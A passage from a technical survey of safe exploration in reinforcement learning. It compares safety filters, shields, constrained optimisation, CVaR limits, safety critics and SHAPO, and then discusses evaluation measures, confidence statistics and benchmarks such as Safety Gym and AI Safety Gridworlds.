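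Pollack compared three set-ups on the three masses in 25 runs each, with 25% uncertainty in the springs and dampers. Without a filter or a curriculum, the agent broke the position limit many times before its policy became stable. SHERPA alone reduced the violations, mainly early on, but slowed learning and often failed to find a backup. SHERPA with the curriculum had considerably fewer violations than either, and its final policies were about as accurate as those of the unprotected agent but varied more. None of these runs used the curriculum alone, but it had been enough to prevent crashes in the earlier tests, so it may well account for most of the improvement.

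The quadrotor test was a proof of concept in which a simulated drone had to stay within 30° of level and below 3 m/s along each horizontal axis. The agent started from a stable policy and learned to control pitch in the first stage and both pitch and roll in the second, while an ordinary controller handled the rest. In the demonstration runs, the curriculum led to fewer violations and a smaller error in the final policy than SHERPA alone. Every intermediate policy was stable, but some violations remained because the uncertain model still made backups hard to find. Training in one direction at a time kept the uncertainty from affecting the other direction, and the firmer control law from the first stage then reduced the effect of the uncertainty in the second.

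### Estimating the model during learning

These versions of SHERPA need a model with error bounds before they start. De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen (2022), in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns*, let the system build its own model as it runs. The designer specifies only how many state variables and controls there are. The method assumes that the next state depends linearly on the current state and action and on the target the system has to follow, and it fits the coefficients by least squares:

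θ = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀb

where θ contains the estimated coefficients, P the recorded states and actions, and b the states that followed. The differences between the fitted model and the data supply the error bounds. Such bounds reflect only the data seen so far and do not certainly contain the true values, so the argument for SHERPA's safety becomes statistical.

De Buysscher and colleagues also changed the search for backups so that each candidate is a control law instead of a fixed series of actions. A control law responds to the current state, so the same backup can brake harder if the vehicle is moving faster than expected. Most candidates are randomly altered copies of the agent's current policy, and a few are completely random. Once the policy is reasonably good, small variations on it are much more likely than random actions to bring the system back.

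On a chain of three masses, the agent had to make the last mass follow a wave-shaped target. Without a filter or a curriculum, its control became unstable after two updates. With both, it learned to follow the target. At first, the curriculum was safe without a filter, as in Pollack's tests, so De Buysscher and colleagues added noise to the measurements to provoke unstable updates for SHERPA to prevent.

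The quadrotor experiment better separates the effect of the curriculum from that of SHERPA. The agent took over yaw first, then roll, pitch and altitude, while a conventional controller handled whatever the agent had not yet learned. The roll and pitch angles had to stay within 30°. An agent that tried to learn everything at once, without SHERPA, constantly exceeded these limits. With the curriculum alone, the drone still exceeded them while learning roll and pitch. When SHERPA was active in those two stages, the drone stayed within the limits throughout.

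This is the clearest benefit from SHERPA in the curriculum studies, but it was shown with a simple model of the drone. The equations were linear, described the drone only near a hover and treated its axes as independent, so SHERPA had to check only the coordinates the agent was learning. Even so, 40 seconds of simulated flight took more than three hours on a 2013 laptop, which is at least 270 times slower than a real drone would require.

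### Before the estimate is good

In the test with three masses, the first model estimate was available after 5.8 seconds. SHERPA was switched off until then, so nothing prevented the system from entering a fatal state. De Buysscher and colleagues call this the major drawback of the design. A quadrotor flying at 1.2 m/s would cover 7 m in that time, which is far enough to hit a wall from the middle of a 10 m room.

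The wait cannot be eliminated, because the estimate needs varied data. Suppose the true system is x′ = 1.0x + 1.0u and the controller always applies u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. The system x′ = 1.2x + 1.4u would also give 0.5x under this controller, so the agent cannot tell the two apart, however much of this data it collects. The difference matters when the control stops, because the true system's state then stays constant, while the other's would grow by 20% per step. The agent therefore has to add random inputs, called excitation, while it has no protection.

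In the quadrotor experiment, the conventional controller provided some protection by keeping the other axes steady, and the agent brought SHERPA's first backup policy from the previous stage. However, De Buysscher and colleagues had calculated the conventional controller with a standard method that requires a model, which a designer who knew nothing about the drone could not have done. In practice, such a designer would need some other source of safety, such as a tether, a large empty space, or a rough model with very wide bounds that SHERPA uses until the data justify narrower ones.

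The estimate can also get worse later. The random inputs go through the filter with the agent's action, so SHERPA removes them whenever it overrides the agent. The new data are then less informative, and the error bounds may widen. Wider bounds make backups harder to find, which leads to more overrides and even less informative data. De Buysscher and colleagues observed that this cycle can destabilise the system's learning and safety. They suggest treating the random inputs as part of the model's uncertainty, so that SHERPA can approve an action with the inputs included.

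### What other filters require

For a designer who can supply more knowledge in advance, one alternative to SHERPA is a shield built from a formal specification, as proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018). The designer writes the safety rule in a logical language that can refer to time, and supplies a simplified model that has a finite number of states and allows for everything the real environment might do. An algorithm then treats safety as a game against the environment and calculates the states from which the agent can always keep to the rule. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in these states.

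For example, a rule might require that a 100-litre tank never overflows and that its valve, once opened, stays open for three steps. If the open valve lets in up to 2 litres per step and there may be no outflow, the shield must block the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 94 litres. Like graph pruning, this calculation removes states with no safe continuation, but a formal rule can also depend on past events. The drawback is that the model grows quickly, because each new variable multiplies the number of states.

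Control barrier functions keep the margin h to the edge of the safe region from shrinking too fast, without dividing the state space into pieces. They usually take less computation than a predictive filter. However, a suitable h is hard to find, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that these functions do not guarantee that the required control is within the machine's limits.

Suppose a quadrotor is 1 m from a wall and flying towards it at 1.2 m/s, and the designer has set h to the distance from the wall. If h may shrink by at most 10% in a half-second step, the quadrotor must still be at least 0.9 m away at the next step. Even at its maximum braking of 0.6 m/s², it would be only 0.475 m away, so no available action satisfies the condition. The designer would have to subtract the stopping distance from h, which requires knowing how hard the quadrotor can brake.

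In the version by Cheng and colleagues, a neural network learns the filter's corrections from earlier rounds of training and adds them to the agent's output. The agent therefore explores around actions that the filter has already made safer, instead of rediscovering each correction. As with any policy trained behind a filter, this does not make it safe to remove the filter.

Model predictive shielding requires a backup policy and, in its original form, known dynamics. Before each action, it simulates one step of the learned policy followed by several steps of the backup policy. If the backup policy reaches a state where it can keep the system safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The method uses no random search, but the backup policy ignores the task, so a robot may repeatedly brake or turn back without making progress.

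Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, a planner searches for a recovery that is safe and also makes progress. The planner can look only a few steps ahead, so it uses the learned policy to estimate later rewards. The agent also learns from the planner's choices. The reward lost to imperfect recoveries has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. In their experiments, the trained policies rarely needed the shield. The method has to solve a planning problem at each intervention, and it still needs a backup policy in case the planner finds no recovery.

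RECREG, the 2026 shield, learns its own backup policy, so its protection depends on how good that policy has become.

| Filter | What the designer supplies | What it guarantees if that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | A bounding model, a warning signal and a safe start | Safety for as long as the search keeps finding backups |
| Shield from a formal specification | A written rule and a finite model of all possible behaviour | The agent never breaks the rule |
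| Control barrier function | A function h, a model and sufficiently strong controls | The system stays in the safe region, or does so with high probability if the model is learned |
| Model predictive shielding | Known dynamics, a backup policy and states where it can remain safe | The backup policy can always bring the system to such a state |
| Model predictive safety filter | The constraints, a model with bounded error and a safe end region with its controller | A safe continuation always exists |

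SHERPA has the weakest guarantee in the table because the other filters have a fixed response to a bad proposal from the agent, but it can start without a description of the forbidden states. A predictive filter or shield is the better choice for a drone in a mapped room, where an engineer can specify the limits and design a controller that makes the drone stop and hover. In an unmapped building, a designer could still use either one by marking everything beyond the sensor's range as forbidden and updating the limits during the flight. The drone would then have to be able to stop within the space it has already seen, but it would not have to return to a state it has visited.

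## Limiting accidents without excluding them

Each of the filters above needs a model, a backup policy or advance knowledge of where the dangers are. A designer who has none of these can still set a limit on the agent's average harm and let it learn from its accidents. Some accidents will then happen, mostly early in training.

### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a limit d to the ordinary kind. At each step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, or it might be the electricity that a vehicle uses, with the battery's capacity as the limit. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J_r(π) among those that satisfy

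J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Because the limit applies to an average, individual episodes can exceed it. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives a two-step example. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for no reward and no cost. If the expected cost may not exceed 1.8, the best policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step. This policy meets the limit exactly, but 81% of episodes have a cost of 2.

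### Putting a price on accidents

A common way to solve the problem is to combine the two quantities in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Suppose an opponent chooses the multiplier λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. If a policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to J_r(π). If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. The policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J_r(π) within the limit.

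In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy on the adjusted reward r − λc, then moves λ against the slope of L, which is −(J_c − d). With step size η, this gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and can fall again once the cost is safely below it.

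Suppose a warehouse robot gets more reward by driving faster but then hits more shelves. With an average of n collisions per episode, it can get a reward of 10n − n²/4. If each collision carries a penalty of λ, the robot does best at n = 20 − 2λ. The limit is 5 collisions, so the right penalty is 7.5, but the designer does not know this and starts at zero. The table shows three updates with η = 0.25, assuming that the robot finds the best policy for each new penalty.

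| Round | Price λ | Collisions per episode | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

The robot exceeds the limit in every round because only excess collisions raise the penalty. If each round lasts 100 episodes, it has about 3,000 more collisions than the limit allows before it settles down. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) observe that the Lagrangian method often violates constraints during training, so it may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial.

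A larger step size η raises the collision penalty faster but can cause oscillation, because a real policy takes time to respond. Suppose the robot moves only halfway to its new best policy in each round. With η = 1, the penalty overshoots to 20, and the robot almost stops driving and has 0.6 collisions per episode. The penalty then falls too far, and collisions climb back to 7.1 per episode.

Control engineers know this behaviour from integral control, which reacts only to the accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added terms for the current error and its rate of change:

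λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe)

Here e is the excess J_c − d, Σe is its running total, Δe is its latest change, and the K's are weights. With K_P and K_I both set to 0.25 and no third term, the slow-responding robot's penalty per collision goes to 7.5 after the first round and stays there. Collisions then fall to 12.5, 8.75 and 6.9 without overshooting. These rounds still exceed the limit because the penalty responds only to past collisions. Researchers are still refining such controllers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 version based on active disturbance rejection control.

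### Limiting the worst outcomes

Two policies can have the same average cost and very different accidents. Here are the costs of ten episodes under each of two policies:

| Policy | Costs of ten episodes | Mean | Mean of the worst two | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 12 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 28, 60 | 10 | 44 | 60 |

A limit of 10 on the expected cost accepts both. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them, because it is the mean cost of the worst outcomes. For a chosen fraction α, it is

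CVaR_α = E[C | C ≥ q]

where C is the cost of an episode and q is the level that a share α of episodes reach or exceed. With α at 0.2, the CVaR is 11.5 for policy A and 44 for policy B. With α at 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

Yang's Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) uses this measure. It applies the same kind of penalty as before, but the penalty rises when the CVaR exceeds the limit. In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazardous area. Each step in the area counted as 1, an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the limit was 15. Yang trained each method three times and tested the final policies in 300 episodes.

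| Method in Yang's test | Quantity limited to 15 | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor Critic | None | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Constrained policy optimization | Mean | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| Soft Actor Critic with a Lagrangian | Mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | Mean of the worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | Mean of the worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
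| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | Mean of the worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The Lagrangian version met its limit, but 99% of its total cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. Those episodes were also far worse than the worst episodes of the agent with no limit. Each method had only three training runs, so a single poor policy could account for much of this. WCSAC with α at 0.1 kept even the worst tenth of its episodes within the limit, but it had the lowest return in the table.

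The agent has to estimate the CVaR, which is hard because it depends on rare outcomes. Yang's first version treats the cost as normally distributed, which can underestimate the CVaR when the distribution has a long tail. For the worst tenth of policy B's outcomes, the true CVaR is 60, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (18.5) gives about 42. A later version learns the whole distribution from data. In complex environments, it was the only tested agent to satisfy the constraint after limited training.

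*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier CVaR methods also had fewer violations than methods that limit the mean. But neither kind of limit gives any protection until the agent has seen some costs. Yang accepts that safety during training cannot be ensured when an agent learns from scratch.

### Learning to predict failure

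A safety critic is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. It can identify a dangerous action before an accident happens, whereas a penalty for accidents changes the policy only afterwards. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train one using only a signal that is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise.

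The critic Q_C(s, a) learns much as Q-learning does, with failures in place of rewards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

c + γQ_C(s′, a′)

where c is the failure signal and a′ is an action that the current policy would take in the next state s′. When a walking robot falls, the estimate for its last action rises towards 1. With repeated training, the estimates for earlier actions rise too. If γ is 0.99 and a fall is certain to happen ten steps later, the estimate should approach 0.9. A critic can therefore learn to recognise lead-to-fatal states without a model, but only after the agent has failed from them or from similar ones.

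A critic network's estimates of danger are unreliable for actions that the agent has rarely tried. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the training objective that raises the estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the stored data. These effects cancel out where the two sets of actions match, but when the policy favours new actions, the critic overestimates the danger, which is why they call it conservative.

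The critic also screens actions. The agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if Q_C(s, a) is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not it passes. With γ at 0.99, χ at 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate was 5%, ε is negative and no correctly estimated probability can pass, so the agent simply takes the action that looks safest.

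Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The term ζ is the error from measuring V on a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger. The last term accounts for the change in the policy and depends on δ, the largest change permitted per update, and ε_C, the largest average difference in failure risk between the new policy's actions and the old policy's.

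The bound can be too loose to be useful. If γ is 0.99 and both δ and ε_C are 0.01, the last term is 14, although a probability cannot exceed 1. To cancel this term, the critic would have to overestimate danger by about 0.14 on average, or 14 times ε_C. The bound also does not precisely account for the network's errors early in training, when the agent has seen few failures.

Their experiments are better evidence. In five simulated tasks, a point robot and a car avoided traps, a robot arm pushed a block without toppling it or pushing it out of bounds, and a four-legged robot walked without falling. The critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and the agents learned the tasks about as well or better. The walking robot began with a controller that could already keep it standing. Even with χ at zero, quite a few failures occurred early on, and the failure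 rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the limits they tested.

### SHAPO

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, changes how the agent learns from its data. It starts from the idea that a policy is unreliable where it rests on little data, and measures this by the policy's sensitivity to small changes in the parameters of its neural network. If a tiny change would make the policy much worse, the data were not enough to determine how the agent should behave.

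An ordinary update computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the parameters most improves the objective, and moves that way. SHAPO (Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization) first takes a small trial step in the opposite sense, towards a worse policy:

ε_down = −√(2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) F⁻¹g

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each parameter, and δ now limits how much the trial step may change those probabilities. SHAPO computes a new gradient at this worse policy, then applies it to the original parameters.

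SHAPO therefore makes larger updates in response to rare bad actions. Suppose the policy draws a single number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With δ at 0.005, the update for an action three standard deviations from the mean is about 30% larger than usual if the action turned out badly and about 24% smaller if it turned out well. For an action one standard deviation from the mean, the update changes by only 1%.

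Mani and colleagues also give a statistical interpretation. If n independent samples determine the parameters, the trial step leads to the most plausible policy among those whose return would fall in the worst α of possibilities. The required step size is

δ = z²/(2n)

where z is the matching point of the standard normal distribution. For the worst 5%, z is −1.645, so 10,000 samples give a δ of about 0.00014. In most of their experiments the best value was 0.0001. However, successive samples from a moving robot are not independent, so they could not determine n and tuned δ by trial instead. If all 10 million steps of a training run counted as independent, a δ of 0.0001 would mean planning for an outcome 45 standard deviations below the mean, so the percentage should not be taken literally.

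They tested SHAPO on four simulated tasks, the first two from the Safety Gym benchmark:

| Task | What the agent must do | What counts as a cost | Limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Reach a random goal | Entering unsafe areas | 10 | 10 million |
| PointButton1 | Press buttons in the right order | Wrong presses and other hazards | 10 | 10 million |
| Ant | Run fast on four legs | Falling | 0 | 5 million |
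| Walker2d | Run fast on two legs | Falling | 0 | 5 million |

SHAPO is added to other algorithms, so the experiments compared four existing methods with and without it, over five training runs each: constrained policy optimization, the PID Lagrangian method, CRPO and SauteRL. CRPO updates the policy to reduce cost when cost is above the limit and to raise reward otherwise. SauteRL includes the remaining cost budget in the state, which makes it unusable with a limit of zero, so it was not tested on the two running tasks, where the limit was zero.

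Across the tasks and methods, SHAPO improved safety, return or both. On PointGoal1, SauteRL already had the lowest cost per step, and SHAPO lowered it further without reducing the return. With the PID Lagrangian method, SHAPO gave a better trade-off between return and cost at every starting penalty weight tested. Mani and colleagues show the returns and costs only in graphs, so these gains are hard to quantify exactly.

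SHAPO also reduced the cost incurred in bad episodes, measured at the 95th percentile for Ant and the 80th for Walker2d. On Walker2d, the 95th percentile stayed near one fall per episode, which suggests that at least one episode in twenty still ended in a fall.

Further tests support the explanation. Applying the trial step only to the policy made exploration safer, but applying it only to the part of the agent that estimates returns did not. Adding SHAPO to ordinary PPO reduced falls in the two running tasks but made little difference to a simulated cheetah that cannot fail. However, Mani and colleagues tuned SHAPO's two settings on these tasks while keeping the other methods at published settings. The extra computation was modest, lengthening a 10-million-step run from 85 minutes to 100.

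SHAPO still begins with a random policy, and it can give bad outcomes extra weight only after they appear in its data. It makes learning less harmful but provides no protection at the start.

### When accidents are acceptable

Limiting accidents without excluding them is reasonable when each accident is minor and reversible, as when a warehouse robot bumps a padded shelf or an agent trains in a simulator, but not when one accident can injure someone or destroy the only machine. A limit of 3% per episode, the value in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' main comparison, permits 30 failures in 1,000 episodes. At that rate, a machine that cannot survive a failure would have less than a 5% chance of lasting 100 episodes.

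A designer can also let accidents happen where they do little harm. Yang trains a "safe guide" in a controlled environment, where it learns to explore widely with few accidents before the real task is known. In the real task, the guide helps choose actions while a new policy learns from it, and the guide's influence fades as the new policy improves.

A cautious policy from another source can serve a similar purpose. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues proved that their method, SOOPER, stays safe throughout learning by falling back on such a policy when necessary. The policy can come from limited records or an imperfect simulator, so a designer with either should consider this approach before accepting accidents. For a machine with both minor and serious dangers, a filter could block the serious ones while a cost limit covers the minor ones.

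### Whether hard guarantees are really available

Defenders of this approach reply that methods with stronger guarantees depend on knowledge designers often lack. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give as examples a function that checks whether a state is safe, a default safe controller, prior knowledge of the unsafe states, and a model of the dynamics. Their own method needs only a signal that a failure has occurred.

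Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if random disturbances have no upper bound, it is generally impossible to ensure that a system never enters an unsafe state. For example, an outdoor drone may meet a stronger gust than its designer allowed for. They therefore guarantee safety only with probability 1 − δ per step, or at least (1 − δ)ᴷ over K steps. With δ at 0.1%, that guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. This guarantee also assumes that the designer knows a probability distribution over the possible dynamics.

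The objection is a good reason to distrust the word "guaranteed", but the two approaches are still not equally safe. A filter with an imperfect model can still block most dangerous actions from the first step. In the Crazyflie simulations, filtering removed nearly all violations during training, even with softened constraints. A newly initialised safety critic has no information about danger, so the agent has to fail before the critic can learn which actions are dangerous.

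## Measuring whether exploration was safe

A claim that a method explores safely may refer to accidents during training, the behaviour of the final policy, or both. The Q-learning agent from the cliff-walking task would appear perfectly safe in a test of its final policy alone once its random moves stopped, however often it had fallen while learning. Yet *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms only by the return and cost of the final policy.

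### What the common measures leave out

| Measure | What it shows | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Violations during training | Damage done while learning | How serious each violation was |
| Violations by the final policy | Whether the finished agent is safe to use | Every accident before training ended |
| Time to first failure | How long a machine would last if it could not survive an accident | All later accidents |
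| Cumulative cost | Total harm, including minor breaches | Whether the harm came from one disaster or many small breaches |
| Share of states explored | How much ground the agent covered | Whether that ground matters for the task |
| Final return | How well the agent does its task | The risks it takes to do so |
| Rate of overrides | How often a safety filter replaced the agent's action | Whether the replacements were necessary |
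| Computing time per step | Whether the method can run in real time | Occasional slow steps, if the study gives only an average |

Time to first failure also varies widely by chance. If an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its first failure comes after 1,000 steps on average, but about one run in twenty fails within 50 steps and about one in twenty lasts 3,000 steps or more.

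Cumulative cost depends on the length of training, so Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide it by the total number of steps. If ρ is this cost rate, T the length of an episode and d the permitted cost per episode, then the average training episode met the limit when

ρT ≤ d

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, T is 1,000 and d is 25, so the cost rate ρ must be at most 0.025. Suppose one agent has a cost of 25 in each of 10,000 episodes. Another has a cost of 250 in each of the first 1,000 episodes and none after that. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, even though the second agent's cost was ten times the limit for the first tenth of its training. Training it for ten times as long would cut its cost rate to 0.0025 without preventing any accidents. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can hide oscillations and that a very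 long run can average away early harm. A graph of cost per episode throughout training avoids both problems.

A high rate of overrides may mean that the agent is reckless or that the filter is too cautious. In a simulator, a researcher can tell which by returning to the state before each override and letting the agent continue without the filter. If only 20 of 100 overridden actions lead to a crash, the other 80 overrides were probably unnecessary. The researcher should also count accidents that happened without an override, since the filter missed them.

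For computing time, the slowest steps matter more than the average. Suppose a controller has 100 milliseconds to make each decision. If it usually takes 20 milliseconds but takes 200 on one step in a hundred, it averages about 22 milliseconds but misses a deadline about every ten seconds.

### Safety without exploration

An agent that never moves has no accidents, so a low accident count is informative only alongside a measure of what the agent learned or achieved. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it. Under this rule, a robot that stands still ranks above one that completes its task at a cost of 26, just over the limit.

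PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a learned penalty for violations, reduced the cost rate of a four-legged robot called Doggo to 22% of its rate under ordinary PPO. But its return was 0% of PPO's, so the robot had hardly learned the task, let alone how to do it safely.

The simplest remedy is to plot return against cost rate, with one point per training run. One method is clearly better than another if it is better on one axis and no worse on the other. If it has fewer accidents but a lower return, the choice depends on how much an accident matters.

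When the aim is to explore rather than earn rewards, the natural measure is the share of safely reachable states the agent visited. The SafeMDP rover did well by this measure, covering over 80% of the Martian terrain it could safely reach. The Delft quadrotor that survived a whole run by flying in a small circle would do badly, because it covered only about 1% of the floor.

### How many clean runs are enough

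Suppose a method completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 independent runs produce no safety violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a violation per run is just under 3%. To show with the same confidence that this probability is below 1 in 1,000, a researcher needs 2,995 runs without a violation.

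| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 25 | 11% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

The real Crazyflie drone made five flights with each policy. Even five perfect flights could not have ruled out a failure rate of 45%.

A failure during the test raises the number of runs required. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs with one failure and about 6,300 with two. If the designer responds to a crash by changing a setting, the count has to start again because the earlier runs tested a different system.

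The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand test flights with one trained policy are good evidence about that policy but weak evidence about the training method, which might produce a dangerous policy next time. For a claim about the method, each training run counts as one trial. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per task. Even if all three runs produce a safe policy, as many as 63% of future runs could produce an unsafe one.

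Comparing methods also requires large samples. Suppose one method crashes in 2 of 100 runs and another in 8 of 100. If the two were equally safe, a gap at least this large would still occur about 10% of the time.

### Survival times with a cut-off

Many studies report how long an agent survives on average but stop each episode at a maximum length. This compresses the difference between a fairly safe method and a very safe one. If the chance of failure is p at every step and episodes stop after T steps, the average recorded length is

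(1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p

Two methods with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per step would survive for 1,000 and 10,000 steps on average if there were no cut-off. With a cut-off at 300 steps, the recorded averages are 259 and 296, so a tenfold difference in failure rate looks like a 14% improvement in survival time.

One of the scores for balancing a pole on a cart in *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) has this property. The agent earns 1 point for each step the pole stays upright, up to the maximum length of the episode. Nunes's test of SHERPA against random actions is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it gives average lengths for episodes that could end at a time limit.

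If the risk of failure is the same at every step, dividing the number of failures by the total number of steps in all episodes gives the correct rate. In the example, about 26% of the first method's episodes end in failure and its episodes last 259 steps on average, so its rate is 0.26/259, or about 0.001 failures per step. The time limit does not bias this rate, because an episode that reaches the limit adds its steps to the total but no failure.

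If the risk changes during an episode, a survival curve is better. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes the share of runs still in progress that survive each failure and multiplies these shares together. Suppose ten drones are flying and one crashes, leaving 90%. Three others then land with flat batteries, which doesn't count as a failure in this test. One of the remaining six crashes later, leaving five-sixths of them. The estimated chance of surviving past the times of both crashes is 0.9 × 5/6, or 75%.

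### Different definitions of risk

Two studies can both report "no violations" and mean different things. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers published from 2017 to 2022 and identified 178 risks, which they sorted into 13 types. Here are seven of the types:

| Type of risk | Number found | What the agent should avoid |
|---|---|---|
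| Hazard state | 36 | An unsafe state from which it can still continue |
| Death state | 32 | A state that ends the task in failure |
| Random transition | 22 | An action that has an unintended result |
| Constraint | 20 | Breaking a rule set by the user |
| Cost | 16 | Actions that carry a charge |
| Variance | 10 | Unpredictable rewards |
| Pollution | 6 | Lasting damage to the surroundings |

Whether exploration counts as safe depends on the definition of risk. A robot that breaks one vase on every trip but always earns the same reward is safe if risk means variance in reward, but not if it means the number of broken vases. In the Delft papers, "fatal state" mainly refers to a death state but can also cover harm to people or property.

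Researchers also disagree about the return condition. Ray and colleagues consider it flawed as a general definition of safety because it rules out useful irreversible actions as well as harmful ones. For example, a robot may be unable to separate two parts after gluing them together, but its owner may want them joined permanently.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also rated each risk on seven attributes, including its severity, how often it occurs and whom it affects. The agent itself was the main victim in 148 of the 178 cases, so the literature they reviewed covers harm to people and property much less. They rated 67 of the risks as having no real-world consequences because these came from abstract problems such as grid worlds.

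None of the risks whose frequency could be rated had a probability below 1%, though 35 risks could not be rated. This probability is the chance of a bad result when the agent takes a relevant action, not the failure rate of a trained agent. Still, it suggests that the experiments rarely included dangers such as a sudden gust that strikes once in 10,000 flights, so a method may pass all these tests without being tested on them.

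### The main benchmarks

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the earliest of the four main benchmarks, is a set of small grid tasks. One of them, island navigation, is about safe exploration. A robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. It should never enter the water, "even during learning". However, the official score is just the reward, which is 50 for reaching the goal minus 1 per step, so researchers have to count separately how often the robot entered the water during training.

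Leike and colleagues trained each of their two algorithms 20 times and removed the worst 25% of runs to reduce the variance of the results. That is a poor choice for a safety test, since a method that failed disastrously in one run out of five could still look flawless.

Language models can score near the estimated maximum on the island without any training on it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the grid as text, without explaining the goal or the dangers. The models averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 points, where the estimated maximum is about 45. These are averages of total reward, so the two-point gap between the best and worst models could be due to slightly longer routes or to a few drownings per hundred episodes.

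The same models failed a related task in which the position of a safe crossing over lava changes. Their average scores ranged from −6.5 to −54.7, against an estimated maximum of 40. The weakest model did worse than standing still for all 50 steps, which would have scored −50. In one episode, a model wrongly concluded it was in line with the gap and walked into the lava. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The experiment also tested only what the models already knew, so it did not measure how safely they would learn something new.

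OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the benchmark's aim as measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. Three simulated robots, which move continuously, have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Of the four benchmarks, Safety Gym has the clearest measure of accidents during learning, because the cost rate covers every training step.

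In the original results, averaged over 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian finished with almost no excess cost, but its cost rate over the whole of training was still about a quarter of ordinary PPO's. Its return was also about a quarter of PPO's. Constrained policy optimization kept 78% of PPO's return, but its cost rate was 65% of PPO's and it exceeded the cost limit on almost every task. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep having accidents to learn about them.

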